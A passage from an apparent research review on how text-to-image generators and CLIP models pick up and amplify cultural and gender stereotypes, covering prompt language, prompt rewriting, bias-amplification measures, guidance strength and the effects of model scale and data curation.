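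Adding a nationality can also change features that seem unrelated to it, such as gender. In a smaller test with 100 pictures per prompt, Stable Diffusion 3 drew men in 78% of the pictures for "doctor", 98% for "Indian doctor" and 100% for "Iranian doctor". Dehdashtian and colleagues suspect that the developers balanced the data for doctors in general, which would not cover every combination of job and nationality. They also report higher stereotype scores for countries with fewer internet users, but they compared only three countries and looked for different features in each.

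### What the first steps contain

To find out when a feature enters a picture, the researchers calculated the direction in which the feature changes at each step. For age, this is

δ = v(x_t, t, "old") − v(x_t, t, "young")

The cosine similarity between δ and the model's actual velocity is positive when a step makes the person look older. In one FLUX.1 picture of an Iranian, the person's age and beard took shape within the first three steps, and little changed after the twentieth. In 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, the turban also appeared mainly in the early steps.

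The researchers then previewed the finished picture by extending the first step's velocity to the end of the generation process. For "Iranian person", the previews appeared to show a turban and beard, even when the finished picture had neither. They conclude that the models are predisposed towards these stereotypes.

The first-step preview shows a strong association, but it is close to the average picture for the prompt, so it would show a beard even if the model copied its training data faithfully. The first steps usually settle the large shapes in any picture, so the early timing isn't specific to stereotypes. The timing matters more for fixing the problem, because a correction that acted only on the last steps would probably come too late.

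### When the language of the prompt is a cue

The language of a prompt, as well as its meaning, can add cultural signs to an image. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, used seven open models to generate pictures of people from 171 cultures. Native speakers translated the prompts from English into 13 other languages. The prompts covered the same range of people in every language, so features that appear more often in the images for one language must come from the language.

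Prompts in Finnish often produced snowy forests. One version of Stable Diffusion drew trees in more than 68% of its pictures for these prompts, although few of the prompts had anything to do with Finland. Prompts in Amharic, a language of Ethiopia, often led Stable Diffusion 3 to draw dry, sandy landscapes. When AltDiffusion, a multilingual model, was given prompts in Hindi, more than 16% of the descriptions of its pictures contained a word such as "saree".

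To compare the pull of the language with that of the named culture, Holtermann and colleagues gave each picture a score:

SoS = cos(culture average, picture) − cos(language average, picture)

The culture average is the mean vector of all pictures for a culture, whatever the prompt language, and the language average is the mean vector of all pictures prompted in a language. A negative score means that a picture looks more like others prompted in the same language than like others of the same culture. The mean score was negative for six of the seven models. Mean scores were small, from −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL to +0.05 for AltDiffusion, but scores varied a lot by language.

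The most likely reason is that the models understand some languages badly. AltDiffusion mostly followed the named culture, but it relied more on the language for Finnish, Hindi and Amharic, which its developers hadn't explicitly included in its training. A model that can't interpret a Finnish request for a Kenyan woman may still recognise the text as Finnish. If the Finnish captions in its training data mostly accompanied pictures of Finland, the language works as a shortcut to what the picture should show, but the shortcut fails when a Finnish speaker wants a picture of somewhere else.

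The language of a prompt can also add content that isn't a national stereotype. When the prompt was in Hindi, Japanese, Arabic or several other languages, more than 30% of the descriptions of Kandinsky 3's pictures contained words such as "butterflies" or "dreamlike". This looks like a default style for text that the model can't interpret.

### Words the user never wrote

Commercial image generators often use a language model to rewrite a prompt, usually adding detail, before the image model receives it. Users generally can't switch this off, and the ordinary web interfaces don't show them the new wording. For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected rewritten prompts from three systems that let programmers see them: OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5, and Google's Imagen 4.

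When prompted for "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL-E 3 added the Sydney Opera House behind the politician and a koala in the foreground. For a person doing sports in Egypt, it added the Nile and the pyramids. For a lawyer in Finland, GPT-Image added snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag motif. Prompt rewriting can also add variety. When the prompt was "a family", DALL-E 3 specified an East Asian mother, a White father and three children of other ethnicities.

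The researchers wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects such as housing, work and policing. They submitted each one in English without naming a place, then in 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. This made 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

Their first measure, markedness, is one minus the cosine similarity between the rewritten prompts with and without a place. The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, so the systems' default is closest to an American scene. Britain had the next lowest, and Finnish prompts about Finland reached 0.47. Language may explain part of this, because the prompts without a place were in English, like those for the United States and Britain, although Germany came third with prompts in German.

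High markedness isn't necessarily bad, because a living room in Italy ought to differ from one in America. The second measure, flattening, is meant to find places for which the rewriter uses the same few words whatever the subject:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of added words that are distinctive for the place. Spread is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. Their spread was 77% to 96%, with words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" added to prompts on almost every subject. Flattening therefore also affects rich Western countries.

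The ranking depends partly on the formula. Urman and colleagues say they chose the arithmetic mean to penalise places that score highly on only one part, but a geometric mean would do that better. Only 15% to 22% of the words added for the Swiss and Nordic places were distinctive, so a geometric mean would lower these places' scores considerably. The added words are more informative than the ranking and include "sombrero" and "mariachi" for Mexico, "pyramid" for Egypt, and "desert" and "thobe" (a long robe) for Saudi Arabia.

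### Testing the rewriter separately

Rewriting a prompt to mention a koala might not change the picture if the image model would have drawn one anyway. To check, the researchers ran both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions through Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.2, two open image models that have no rewriting stage. They used only the English prompts for Australia, Britain, India and the United States, about 270 pairs per country. A vision-language model described the pictures, and the researchers counted the words in its descriptions.

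| Word in the picture descriptions | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, rewritten | Stable Diffusion XL, original | Stable Diffusion XL, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "union" (Britain) | 11.7% | 40.1% | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| "decker" (Britain) | 5.5% | 16.1% | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| "desert" (Australia) | 0.0% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| "opus" (Australia) | 1.8% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |

"Union" comes from the Union Jack and "decker" from double-decker buses. "Opus" probably comes from the Sydney Opera House, because software that reduces words to their basic forms can treat "opera" as the plural of "opus".

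Urman and colleagues report that 13 to 15 terms per model became significantly more common with rewritten prompts, and one or two became less common. Their detailed list has 13 increases for each model. Some of these overlap, since "union" and "jack" describe one flag, and "arid" and "desert" the same landscape. A few, such as "sunset", aren't national stereotypes. Still, both versions of each prompt were run on the same image models with the same settings, so the rewriting must have caused the increases.

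The evidence from markedness is weaker. Markedness rose significantly for all four countries with FLUX.2, but the largest typical increase was for the United States, where the rewriter added few distinctive words. Longer, more detailed prompts may explain some of the rise. Some of the flattening scores for the pictures are also above 1, which the published formula doesn't allow.

India was a partial exception. Even with the original prompts, the image models drew bindis, dhotis (a wrapped garment for men) and curry. Rewriting the prompts added features such as marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (patterns drawn on the ground). With Stable Diffusion XL, the increase in markedness for India wasn't significant, perhaps because the pictures already had so many Indian features.

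A smaller test on Switzerland separated the effect of rewriting prompts from the effect of language. The researchers compared images generated from translated prompts, English prompts that mentioned Switzerland, and rewritten versions of those English prompts. Rewriting added things like lederhosen and fondue. Language alone mostly changed details unrelated to Swiss culture, such as billboards and stovetops.

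These results are hard to explain by the image model's training pictures alone. The rewriter changes the wording of the prompt, and its associations with Australia probably come largely from text. A developer could balance every photograph of Australia in the training data and still get koalas, because an image model that follows instructions will draw a koala when the prompt includes one. Training pictures still matter, since the turbans in the OASIS pictures and the bindis appeared without a rewriter. Across all 31 combinations in the three commercial systems, an average of 33% to 46% of the most distinctive visual terms, depending on the system, were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The image models may have added many of the others.

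### What people from the depicted countries said

Counting the flags and turbans in generated pictures doesn't show whether anyone minds them. For *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini to generate 312 pictures of subjects such as a person, a breakfast or a birthday party. Team members and 16 other people, from eight countries in all, then rated the pictures of their own culture.

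The evaluators found stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning. Clothing was a frequent complaint in five of the eight groups. The garments often came from the right culture but were too elaborate or out of date. One Mexican evaluator wrote that "people simply don't wear this kind of clothes in real life". Pictures of birthday parties in Ireland included leprechaun hats, shamrocks and Irish flags, which are associated with St Patrick's Day.

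Ugandan evaluators called 60% of their pictures demeaning, the highest share of any group. The pictures showed poor, rural scenes even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One evaluator objected that a house "does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025". The imagery usually associated with Uganda seems to have overridden the city in the prompt, so the problem goes beyond a lack of variety.

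The Swiss group found stereotypes in every picture but didn't call any of them demeaning. They said the pictures matched the idealised image Switzerland promotes to tourists. A Ugandan evaluator worried that the pictures of her country would keep tourists away. The same kind of narrowing can therefore flatter one country and harm another, which a stereotype score like the one in OASIS wouldn't show.

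With so few evaluators, the percentages for individual countries are rough. People from the same country also disagreed with each other. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the average over all questions was 0.53 for Pakistan but −0.06 for Nigeria. In the Swiss group, only the German-speaking member, who recognised lederhosen as Bavarian, consistently marked down pictures that showed them. The French speakers were less likely to notice the mistake.

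Kiden and colleagues couldn't tell whether the lederhosen came from the image model or from a rewritten prompt. Urman and colleagues later found that "lederhosen" was among the most distinctive words Imagen's rewriter added to French and Italian prompts about Switzerland, so the rewriter is a plausible source.

Some people couldn't get a recognisable picture of their culture. In an earlier workshop for the same study, a participant from Myanmar said he had tried almost every AI platform to get pictures of Rohingya culture. Even with detailed prompts, the faces and objects in the results were very different from what he had asked for.

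## Do models exaggerate the stereotypes in their data?

An image generator that draws a headscarf on nearly every Muslim could be copying its training data or exaggerating it. Better data would help with copying but might do little about exaggeration. Researchers call the exaggeration "bias amplification", meaning that an association is stronger in a model's output than in some baseline. They disagree about how often it happens, in large part because they choose different baselines.

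### Amplification compared with what?

Exaggeration can be measured against the world, all the training pictures, or only the training pictures whose captions name the group. In the invented collection, 33% of the Muslims in all the pictures wore headscarves, compared with 75% of those in pictures whose captions named the group. Suppose that the figure in the world is 25%, lower than in the pictures because photographers favour people in conspicuous dress. The table compares a generator that samples faithfully from the captioned pictures with one that always picks the most likely option.

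| Generator (invented numbers) | Compared with the world (25%) | Compared with all pictures of Muslims (33%) | Compared with pictures captioned "Muslim" (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples faithfully: 75% | +50 points | +42 points | 0 |
| Always takes the likeliest option: 100% | +75 points | +67 points | +25 points |

The faithful generator amplifies the association a great deal or not at all, depending on the column. People who see its pictures will probably care most about the comparison with the world, but a developer deciding whether to change the data or the model needs the comparison with the captioned pictures.

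A real model's bias amplification score also depends on what the model is compared with. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, had a language model fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about occupations. The same answers scored 0.137 compared with an even split between the pronouns, 0.037 compared with English Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text, and below zero compared with US employment figures.

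### Two ways to measure it

The standard definition comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping* (a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who studied skin tone in COCO). They trained a model to recognise what people in photographs were doing and who was doing it. For an activity o and a gender g, the bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ_g′ c(o, g′)

where c counts how often the two occur together. In the training pictures of cooking, 33% of the cooks were men, so the score for women was 0.67. In the model's predictions for new pictures, only 16% were men, so the score rose to 0.84. The new pictures came from the same source, so the proportions should have been about the same.

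Zhao and colleagues took every activity that leaned towards one gender in the training data and averaged the increase in that gender's score. The average was 5 percentage points over 212 activities, and 7.2 points for those where the gender's score was already above 70%. For 66 kinds of object in COCO, it was 3.6 points.

Wang and Russakovsky found several problems with this measure. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men can be the majority in pictures of an object that is actually associated with women. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the 2017 measure counts ovens as associated with men, even though 56% is below men's overall share of about 71%. When the model linked ovens more strongly with women, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

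The measure also combines two different errors. A model might see a headscarf and wrongly conclude that the woman is Muslim, or it might recognise a Muslim woman and wrongly report a headscarf. Wang and Russakovsky measure these separately. With a for the group and t for the object, the differences are

object to group: Δ = P(model predicts a | t is present) − P(a | t is present)

group to object: Δ = P(model predicts t | a is present) − P(t | a is present)

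They reverse the sign for pairs that occur together less often than expected by chance, then average over all pairs. In the invented collection, 200 of the 300 people in headscarves are Muslim. A model that labels all 300 "Muslim" raises the share from 67% to 100%, an amplification of 33 percentage points from object to group.

Separating errors in predicting gender from errors in predicting objects changed the explanation of one of the best-known results from 2017. Men made up 70% of the people pictured with keyboards but 83% in the model's predictions. The model detected keyboards in fewer pictures of men than it should have, so false detections of keyboards don't explain the increase. Instead, it used keyboards as a proxy for gender, and labelled the person a man in 78% of the pictures that contained one.

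An experiment by Wang and Russakovsky on COCO pictures supports this reading. When they covered the people, the model had to guess gender from the surroundings, and amplification from object to gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049. Amplification from gender to object fell slightly below zero.

Neither measure works well when the data are balanced. If men and women cook equally often in the training pictures, the 2017 formula leaves out cooking because neither gender's share is above one half. *Making Bias Amplification in Balanced Datasets Directional and Interpretable* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) points out that measures based on co-occurrence fail in such cases. A model could still learn to link women with cooking through something nobody counted, such as aprons. Amplification in captions is even harder to measure, because a program first has to turn the sentences into numbers. *A Woman with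 a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) notes that one common measure for captions can give inconsistent results depending on which program is used.

### Why a model that learned the right proportions can still exaggerate

A model that has to give one answer will often amplify the stereotypes in its data, even if its probabilities are perfect. Suppose the only available cue is a headscarf, and 67% of people in headscarves are Muslim. "Muslim" is the most accurate answer for each of them, so the model gives it 100% of the time. It would not amplify the stereotype if it reported "67%" or chose its answers at random in that proportion.

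The cut-off for giving an answer can account for a lot of measured amplification. In the COCO predictions from 2017, the model labelled 75.6% of the people as men, although only 71.2% were. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the proportions matched, amplification by the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' correction, which was designed to reduce amplification, only lowered it to 0.021.

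How much a model exaggerates also depends on which features are easy to recognise. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They divided the training pictures into two classes and inverted the colours of more pictures in one class than in the other. Inversion, which made a picture look like a photographic negative, had nothing to do with what the picture showed, but a network could use it as a clue to the class.

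The networks amplified the correlation whenever it was partial, but couldn't when it was absent or already perfect. They amplified it mainly when inversion was easier to recognise than the class, and especially strongly early in training. When the class was easier to recognise, they weakened the correlation early in training instead. A headscarf is much easier to recognise than a religion, so this result suggests that headscarves are the kind of feature a model will exaggerate. But these networks were small classifiers trained on labelled pictures, not models trained on captions.

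Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) showed in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* that the usual training method overestimates the importance of moderately predictive features when data are scarce. When many of these features point to the same answer, the model can become overconfident in it. This could affect groups that appear in few captioned pictures.

More recent theory sometimes uses the same term for something else. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, analyse a simple type of model, ridge regression, that learns from two groups of people. They compare the gap in error between the groups when one model serves both with the gap when each group has its own model:

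amplification = gap with one shared model / gap with separate models

A value above 1 counts as amplification, which can occur even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no misleading correlation. The measure helps predict which group will see more errors. It doesn't show whether a model draws too many headscarves, because two groups can have equal error rates even if every error follows a stereotype.

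Amplification scores also vary between training runs. Wang and Russakovsky found that models with nearly identical accuracy could have noticeably different scores because of random choices made in training. They checked 48 recent papers on fairness and found that 25 reported results without error bars.

### The amplification paradox

Image generators learn to reproduce their training data, so it is puzzling that they should exaggerate it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for an explanation in Stable Diffusion, whose training pictures and captions are public. They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 pictures for each with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with training pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation, using CLIP to judge gender. With G for the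 percentage of women in the generated pictures and T for the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up about 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. The average amplification over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

But nearly 60% of the captions mentioned gender, which the prompts never did, and caption writers were more likely to mention it when it was unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. Removing the captions that mention gender therefore removes a disproportionate number of women in male-dominated jobs. Among engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, only 10% were women, the same share as in the model's images.

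Seshadri and colleagues then repeated the comparison with training captions that were increasingly similar to the prompts:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

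Most of the apparent amplification disappeared. The model had learned what "engineer" looks like when the caption doesn't mention gender, and the prompt didn't mention it either. This is similar to the headscarf example. The model exaggerates compared with all the pictures, but not compared with those that have relevant captions.

The result in the last row needs some care, because captions that specify gender leave the model almost nothing to exaggerate. When a caption included a gender word, as in "female mechanic", the gender in the generated image matched the training picture more than 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small but three times as large.

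Some amplification remains unexplained. With similar captions and no gender words, amplification was only 1.11 points for the prompt that asked for a face but 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Changing the wording of a prompt can also reverse the majority gender in the images. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

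The study may also miss some of the largest changes, because it excluded occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training data and the other in the output. It would count a drop from 45% women in the data to 10% in the output as strong amplification, but exclude a larger drop from 55% to 10%.

Even if captions explain all of the exaggeration, someone who types "engineer" will still see fewer women than appear in the training pictures. But the explanation changes what a developer should do. Adding pictures of female engineers would help less if their captions all said "female engineer", because the model could keep generating men whenever a prompt didn't mention gender. Seshadri and colleagues suggest collecting or rewriting captions to resemble what users actually type.

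### What the settings of a generator add

Seshadri and colleagues kept the generator's settings fixed, but later studies found that these settings can affect the amount of bias. The most important is the strength of guidance. Doubling it raised the share of headscarves in the invented collection from 75% to 99.7%.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, divide the total bias into two parts. Let Q_w be a group's share in the output at guidance strength w, Q_ref its share at a reference strength (for an ordinary model, no extra guidance), and T the share that the developer wants:

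Q_w − T = (Q_w − Q_ref) + (Q_ref − T)

The part in the first pair of brackets comes from guidance and the rest from the model. If the developer wants headscarves to appear as often as they do among all the Muslims in the pictures, the total bias in the example is 99.7 − 33, or about 67 points, of which guidance contributes 25 and the model 42. If the developer instead wants them to appear as often as they do in the captioned pictures, all of the bias comes from guidance.

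Kim and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, guidance leaves the shares of two groups unchanged if the prompt fits pictures of both groups equally well. In the invented collection, the word "Muslim" fits pictures with a headscarf about 97 times as well as pictures without one, so it does not meet this condition. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the gender skew of FLUX.2 grew with the strength of guidance. A version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had retrained to be balanced became less balanced when the strength of guidance changed.

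Models can also reduce the bias in their data. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained generators on data with a known bias, such as a set of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The same trained model produced output that was less biased than the data with weak guidance and more biased with strong guidance.

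The number of steps a generator takes to turn noise into a picture also affected the bias in its output. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only this number. The share of lawyers who were men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, and it kept rising with more steps even though picture quality soon stopped improving. The researchers suspect that coarse steps introduce errors that push some pictures towards rarer results. They argue that using a very large number of steps comes closest to showing what the model learned, which would mean that the usual faster settings hide some of its bias.

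A single test at the default settings can therefore be misleading. In *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) propose judging a generator by its largest departure from the desired share over a range of guidance strengths. To reduce computation, they train a small model to predict how the shares will change with guidance strength.

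*Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) studied image generators that took no prompts, so neither captions nor guidance can explain its results. When the training data was 90% handwritten sixes and 10% nines, a shallow network produced nearly the same proportions, but deeper ones produced too many sixes. A shallow network with about as many parameters as the deepest one behaved much like the small shallow one, so depth seems to matter more than size. The pattern was similar for celebrity photographs, 58% of which showed women, and there the researchers report an amplification of 12.8 percentage points.

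Their explanation is that deeper networks blend more training examples into each picture, which favours the majority. As a rough illustration, suppose each new picture of a Muslim follows the majority among five captioned training pictures chosen at random. If 25% of the captioned pictures show a bare head and the rest show a headscarf, at least three of the five will show a bare head about 10% of the time. The share of headscarves would then rise from 75% to about 90%, even without guidance. This only illustrates the direction of the effect, because real networks don't follow a majority rule, and they blend similar pictures instead of random ones.

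Matching captions with prompts removes much of the apparent amplification in older versions of Stable Diffusion, but it doesn't show that generators in general copy their data faithfully. Short prompts probably leave the most room for exaggeration, and they seem likely to be common in everyday use.

### How closely do models follow their data?

Girrbach and colleagues tested the link between data and models on a much larger scale. They took words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", that appeared at least 100 times in the captions of LAION-400M. One list supplied 2,261 words and another supplied 356. For each word, they used their gender labels to measure the bias in the data as the percentage of matching pictures that show women, excluding pictures that show both men and women.

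They then measured the bias of CLIP models trained on the same collection. For a word c, they calculated its average similarity to pictures of women (F) and to pictures of men (M):

d(c) = [mean similarity of c to F − mean similarity of c to M] / standard deviation over all the pictures

The researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of each kind of person until they had 100 usable ones or had made 500 in total, then calculated the percentage of women.

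Bias in the data predicted bias in the models well, which is strong evidence that stereotypes in captioned pictures carry over into models. With the larger word list, a straight-line fit explained 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias (R²) when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% with two other sets of pictures. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it explained 64% and 63%, but these models were trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B, so the data bias is only an estimate for them.

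Girrbach and colleagues avoid concluding that models merely copy the data. R² measures how closely the points follow a line, whatever its slope. Suppose a generator doubles every departure from an even split, so that 40% women in the data becomes 30% in the output and 60% becomes 70%. The line would fit perfectly, with an R² of 1, even though the model amplifies every bias. For CLIP, even the slope would be hard to interpret, because data bias is measured as a percentage and model bias in standard deviations.

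R² can be high even when amplification is as extreme as possible. If the percentages of women in the data were spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a generator always drew the more common gender for each word, its output for every word would be either 0% or 100% women. A straight line fitted to these results would still have an R² of 0.75, higher than the real figure for Stable Diffusion. A suitable curve would raise R² by another 0.11. Girrbach and colleagues gained only 0.01 to 0.03 by fitting curves, so real models are probably much less extreme.

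Amplification may explain some of the remaining difference, but other causes are possible. A word can pick up a gender association indirectly, from other words that often appear with it. If "toolbox" usually appears with men, and "apprentice" usually appears with "toolbox", a model may link "apprentice" with men more strongly than expected from how often the two appear together. Errors in the gender labels and words with several meanings may also contribute. Early versions of Stable Diffusion process prompts with OpenAI's CLIP, so some of their associations may come from pictures outside LAION.

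The test was inconclusive for race and ethnicity because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White, so there is no comparable figure for the associations that matter most in the headscarf example.

### First impressions of faces

People also form impressions from faces that no caption states directly, such as whether a stranger looks trustworthy. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested whether 43 CLIP models had learned such impressions. They used 1,004 artificial faces, each rated on 34 attributes by at least 30 people. They scored each face by subtracting its similarity to a description such as "a photo of someone who is shy" from its similarity to the opposite description, then compared the scores with the human ratings.

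CLIP matched human ratings most closely on visible attributes such as happiness, gender and age. The more the raters agreed about an attribute, the more closely CLIP matched them, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 for three families of models. One possible explanation is that CLIP learns impressions from captions, where widely shared impressions appear more consistently. But the correlation would be positive even if CLIP learned every impression equally well, because average ratings are noisier when raters disagree, which limits how closely any model can match them.

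The amount of training data also mattered. For half of the attributes, models trained on 400 million image-text pairs matched human impressions better than models trained on 80 million. Increasing the data from 400 million to 2.3 billion pairs made little difference for most attributes, but it increased the match for trustworthiness and sexuality, which nobody can see in a face. The largest datasets seem to contain enough examples for a model to learn even subtle prejudices.

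This study uses another baseline, the opinions of human raters, and measures agreement instead of strength. A model that ranked the faces exactly as people do would get a perfect score whether it exaggerated or understated the differences between them. The study is good evidence that CLIP reproduces people's impressions, but it doesn't show whether CLIP amplifies them.

Generated pictures can also reflect these impressions. Wolfe and colleagues trained a classifier on the human ratings and applied it to Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo's pictures of Black and White people. It rated the White people as more attractive, happy, memorable and electable. Since the classifier reproduces human judgments, people would probably also form more favourable impressions of the White people in these pictures.

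### From similarity scores to search results

A bias in a model's similarity scores does harm only if it affects something people use, such as an image search. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested how closely bias in the scores is connected to bias in retrieval results. They measured whether the model scored a face as more similar to 25 very positive words or 25 very negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 words, out of about 20,000, that best matched the face, and calculated how positive those words were on average.

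They repeated this for 1,000 faces from each of six groups, such as Black women and White men, and ran similar tests that used words to retrieve pictures. Across 114 analyses with three models, the average correlation between bias in the scores and bias in the results was 0.83. The correlation was higher in larger models and lower for groups that are rare in the training data.

Some correlation is almost guaranteed, because the search ranks words by the same kind of similarity that the bias measure uses. Ghate and colleagues reply that the differences between groups show the link isn't automatic, but they acknowledge that their results don't fully establish causation. A developer who finds a biased association in a model's scores should expect it in the search results too, unless something corrects it in between.

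A search can also turn a small bias into a large one, because users see only the top results. For example, two equally large groups of pictures might have scores for "honest person" that follow bell curves of the same width, with one group's average half a standard deviation higher. The curves overlap heavily, but about 80% of the top 1% of results will come from the higher-scoring group. The cut-off in the COCO predictions has the same effect. The ranking exaggerates the difference even if the similarity scores reflect the captions accurately.

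### When a model's output becomes training data

Generated pictures and machine-written captions can end up on the web, where a crawler may collect them for training the next model. Suppose a generator with strong guidance draws a headscarf in 99.7% of its pictures of Muslims, and these make up half of the pictures captioned "Muslim" in a new collection. The share with a headscarf rises from 75% to about 87%. A new generator that reproduced the proportions in this collection would draw headscarves 87% of the time without any guidance. Comparing its pictures with its own training data would show no amplification, because that data already contains the earlier exaggeration.

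Machine-written captions could have a similar effect. If a captioning model wrote "Muslim" for everyone in a headscarf and nobody else, the share of pictures captioned "Muslim" that show a headscarf would rise from 75% to 100%. The model would also apply the word to the 100 people in headscarves who aren't Muslim, which none of the original captions did. Captions that described the headscarf without guessing at religion would instead weaken the link between headscarves and the word "Muslim".

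These figures are calculated, not measured, and none of the amplification studies described here followed a bias through successive rounds of training. The size of the effect would depend on how much generated material gets past the filters. If a generator's pictures matched the proportions in its training data, training on them would leave the average share at 75%, so the loop strengthens a stereotype only if some step in it already exaggerates that stereotype.

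## Do larger models, cleaner data or later corrections remove the shortcuts?

A developer who wants a model to stop labelling every woman in a headscarf "Muslim" can train a larger model, change the training data or correct the model afterwards. Researchers have tried all three, though mostly on shortcuts that are easier to measure than this one.

### Larger models

Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public contrastive models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They compared each model's accuracy on ImageNet with its worst-group accuracy on two tests for shortcuts.

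In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model has to classify whether a person's hair is blonde. Few of the blonde people are men, so a model that uses gender as a clue will do badly on blonde men. UrbanCars has two misleading clues at once, because each composite picture shows a car against a city or country background and next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The model has to classify the car as a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. A model that relies on the surroundings will misclassify a pickup next to a traffic light on a city street.

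| Rank correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition but no better at UrbanCars. Since large models often differ from small ones in other ways, Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. On UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points. A few large swings strongly affect that average. In one family, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as the models grew. The results are therefore stronger evidence that size doesn't help than that it does harm.

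Accuracy correlated with model size when both clues pointed to the right answer (0.52), but only weakly when both pointed to the wrong one (0.16). Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at using context. If so, a larger model might recognise headscarves, mosques and convent walls more reliably but still give the headscarf too much weight.

More training data went with higher accuracy in both cases, but much of the gain came among the smaller collections. With the unfiltered CommonPool collections, average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 21% with 13 million pairs to 62% with a billion, and was 61% with 12.8 billion. Models trained on the smallest collection classified only 3.8% of ImageNet images correctly, so part of the correlation may arise simply because a model needs a fair amount of data to recognise cars at all.

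Worst-group accuracy can also be low without any shortcut. A model that answered "pickup" for every picture would score zero on its worst group, even though it ignored the surroundings. A general preference for one answer could explain some of the differences in this score between similar models.

These tests are only indirect evidence about stereotypes. The right answer can be seen in the picture, from blonde hair or the shape of a truck, whereas a woman's religion can't. In CelebA, the inference also runs in the opposite direction, from gender to a visible feature. CelebA may not measure a gender shortcut well either, since Yeo and colleagues left it out of their tests after finding no significant gender bias in CLIP's answers there. Neither test requires the model to judge anyone's character or status.

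### Cleaner data

Sarridis and colleagues report that curated data improved worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points. The largest gain was on UrbanCars, where models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% and models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered collection of similar size, averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation.

Their other results make this doubtful. Models trained on DFN-2B, which is also curated and about as large, averaged only 62.8%, so filtering may account for about 9 of the 25 points. DFNDR-2B also uses dataset reinforcement, which adds information from other models to the training pairs. It seems to have been used mainly to train one family of models, MobileCLIP2, whose design could explain part of the gap.

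Another comparison used a filtered and an unfiltered collection, each with about a billion pairs. Training on either collection gave an average of 62.0% on UrbanCars, but training on the filtered one gave scores 28 points higher on CelebA and 23 points higher on ImageNet. Filtering clearly helps models recognise things, but it is much less certain that it helps them resist several shortcuts at once.

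Filtering by CLIP score can also reduce a model's cultural knowledge, as described earlier. It could raise the model's score on cars while leaving fewer training examples that contradict shortcuts about people.

Choosing carefully among existing models takes less effort. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. The model that did better on UrbanCars also did very well on CelebA, but only six of the 194 models were in the top 20 on both tests of shortcuts.

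### More data and offensive labels

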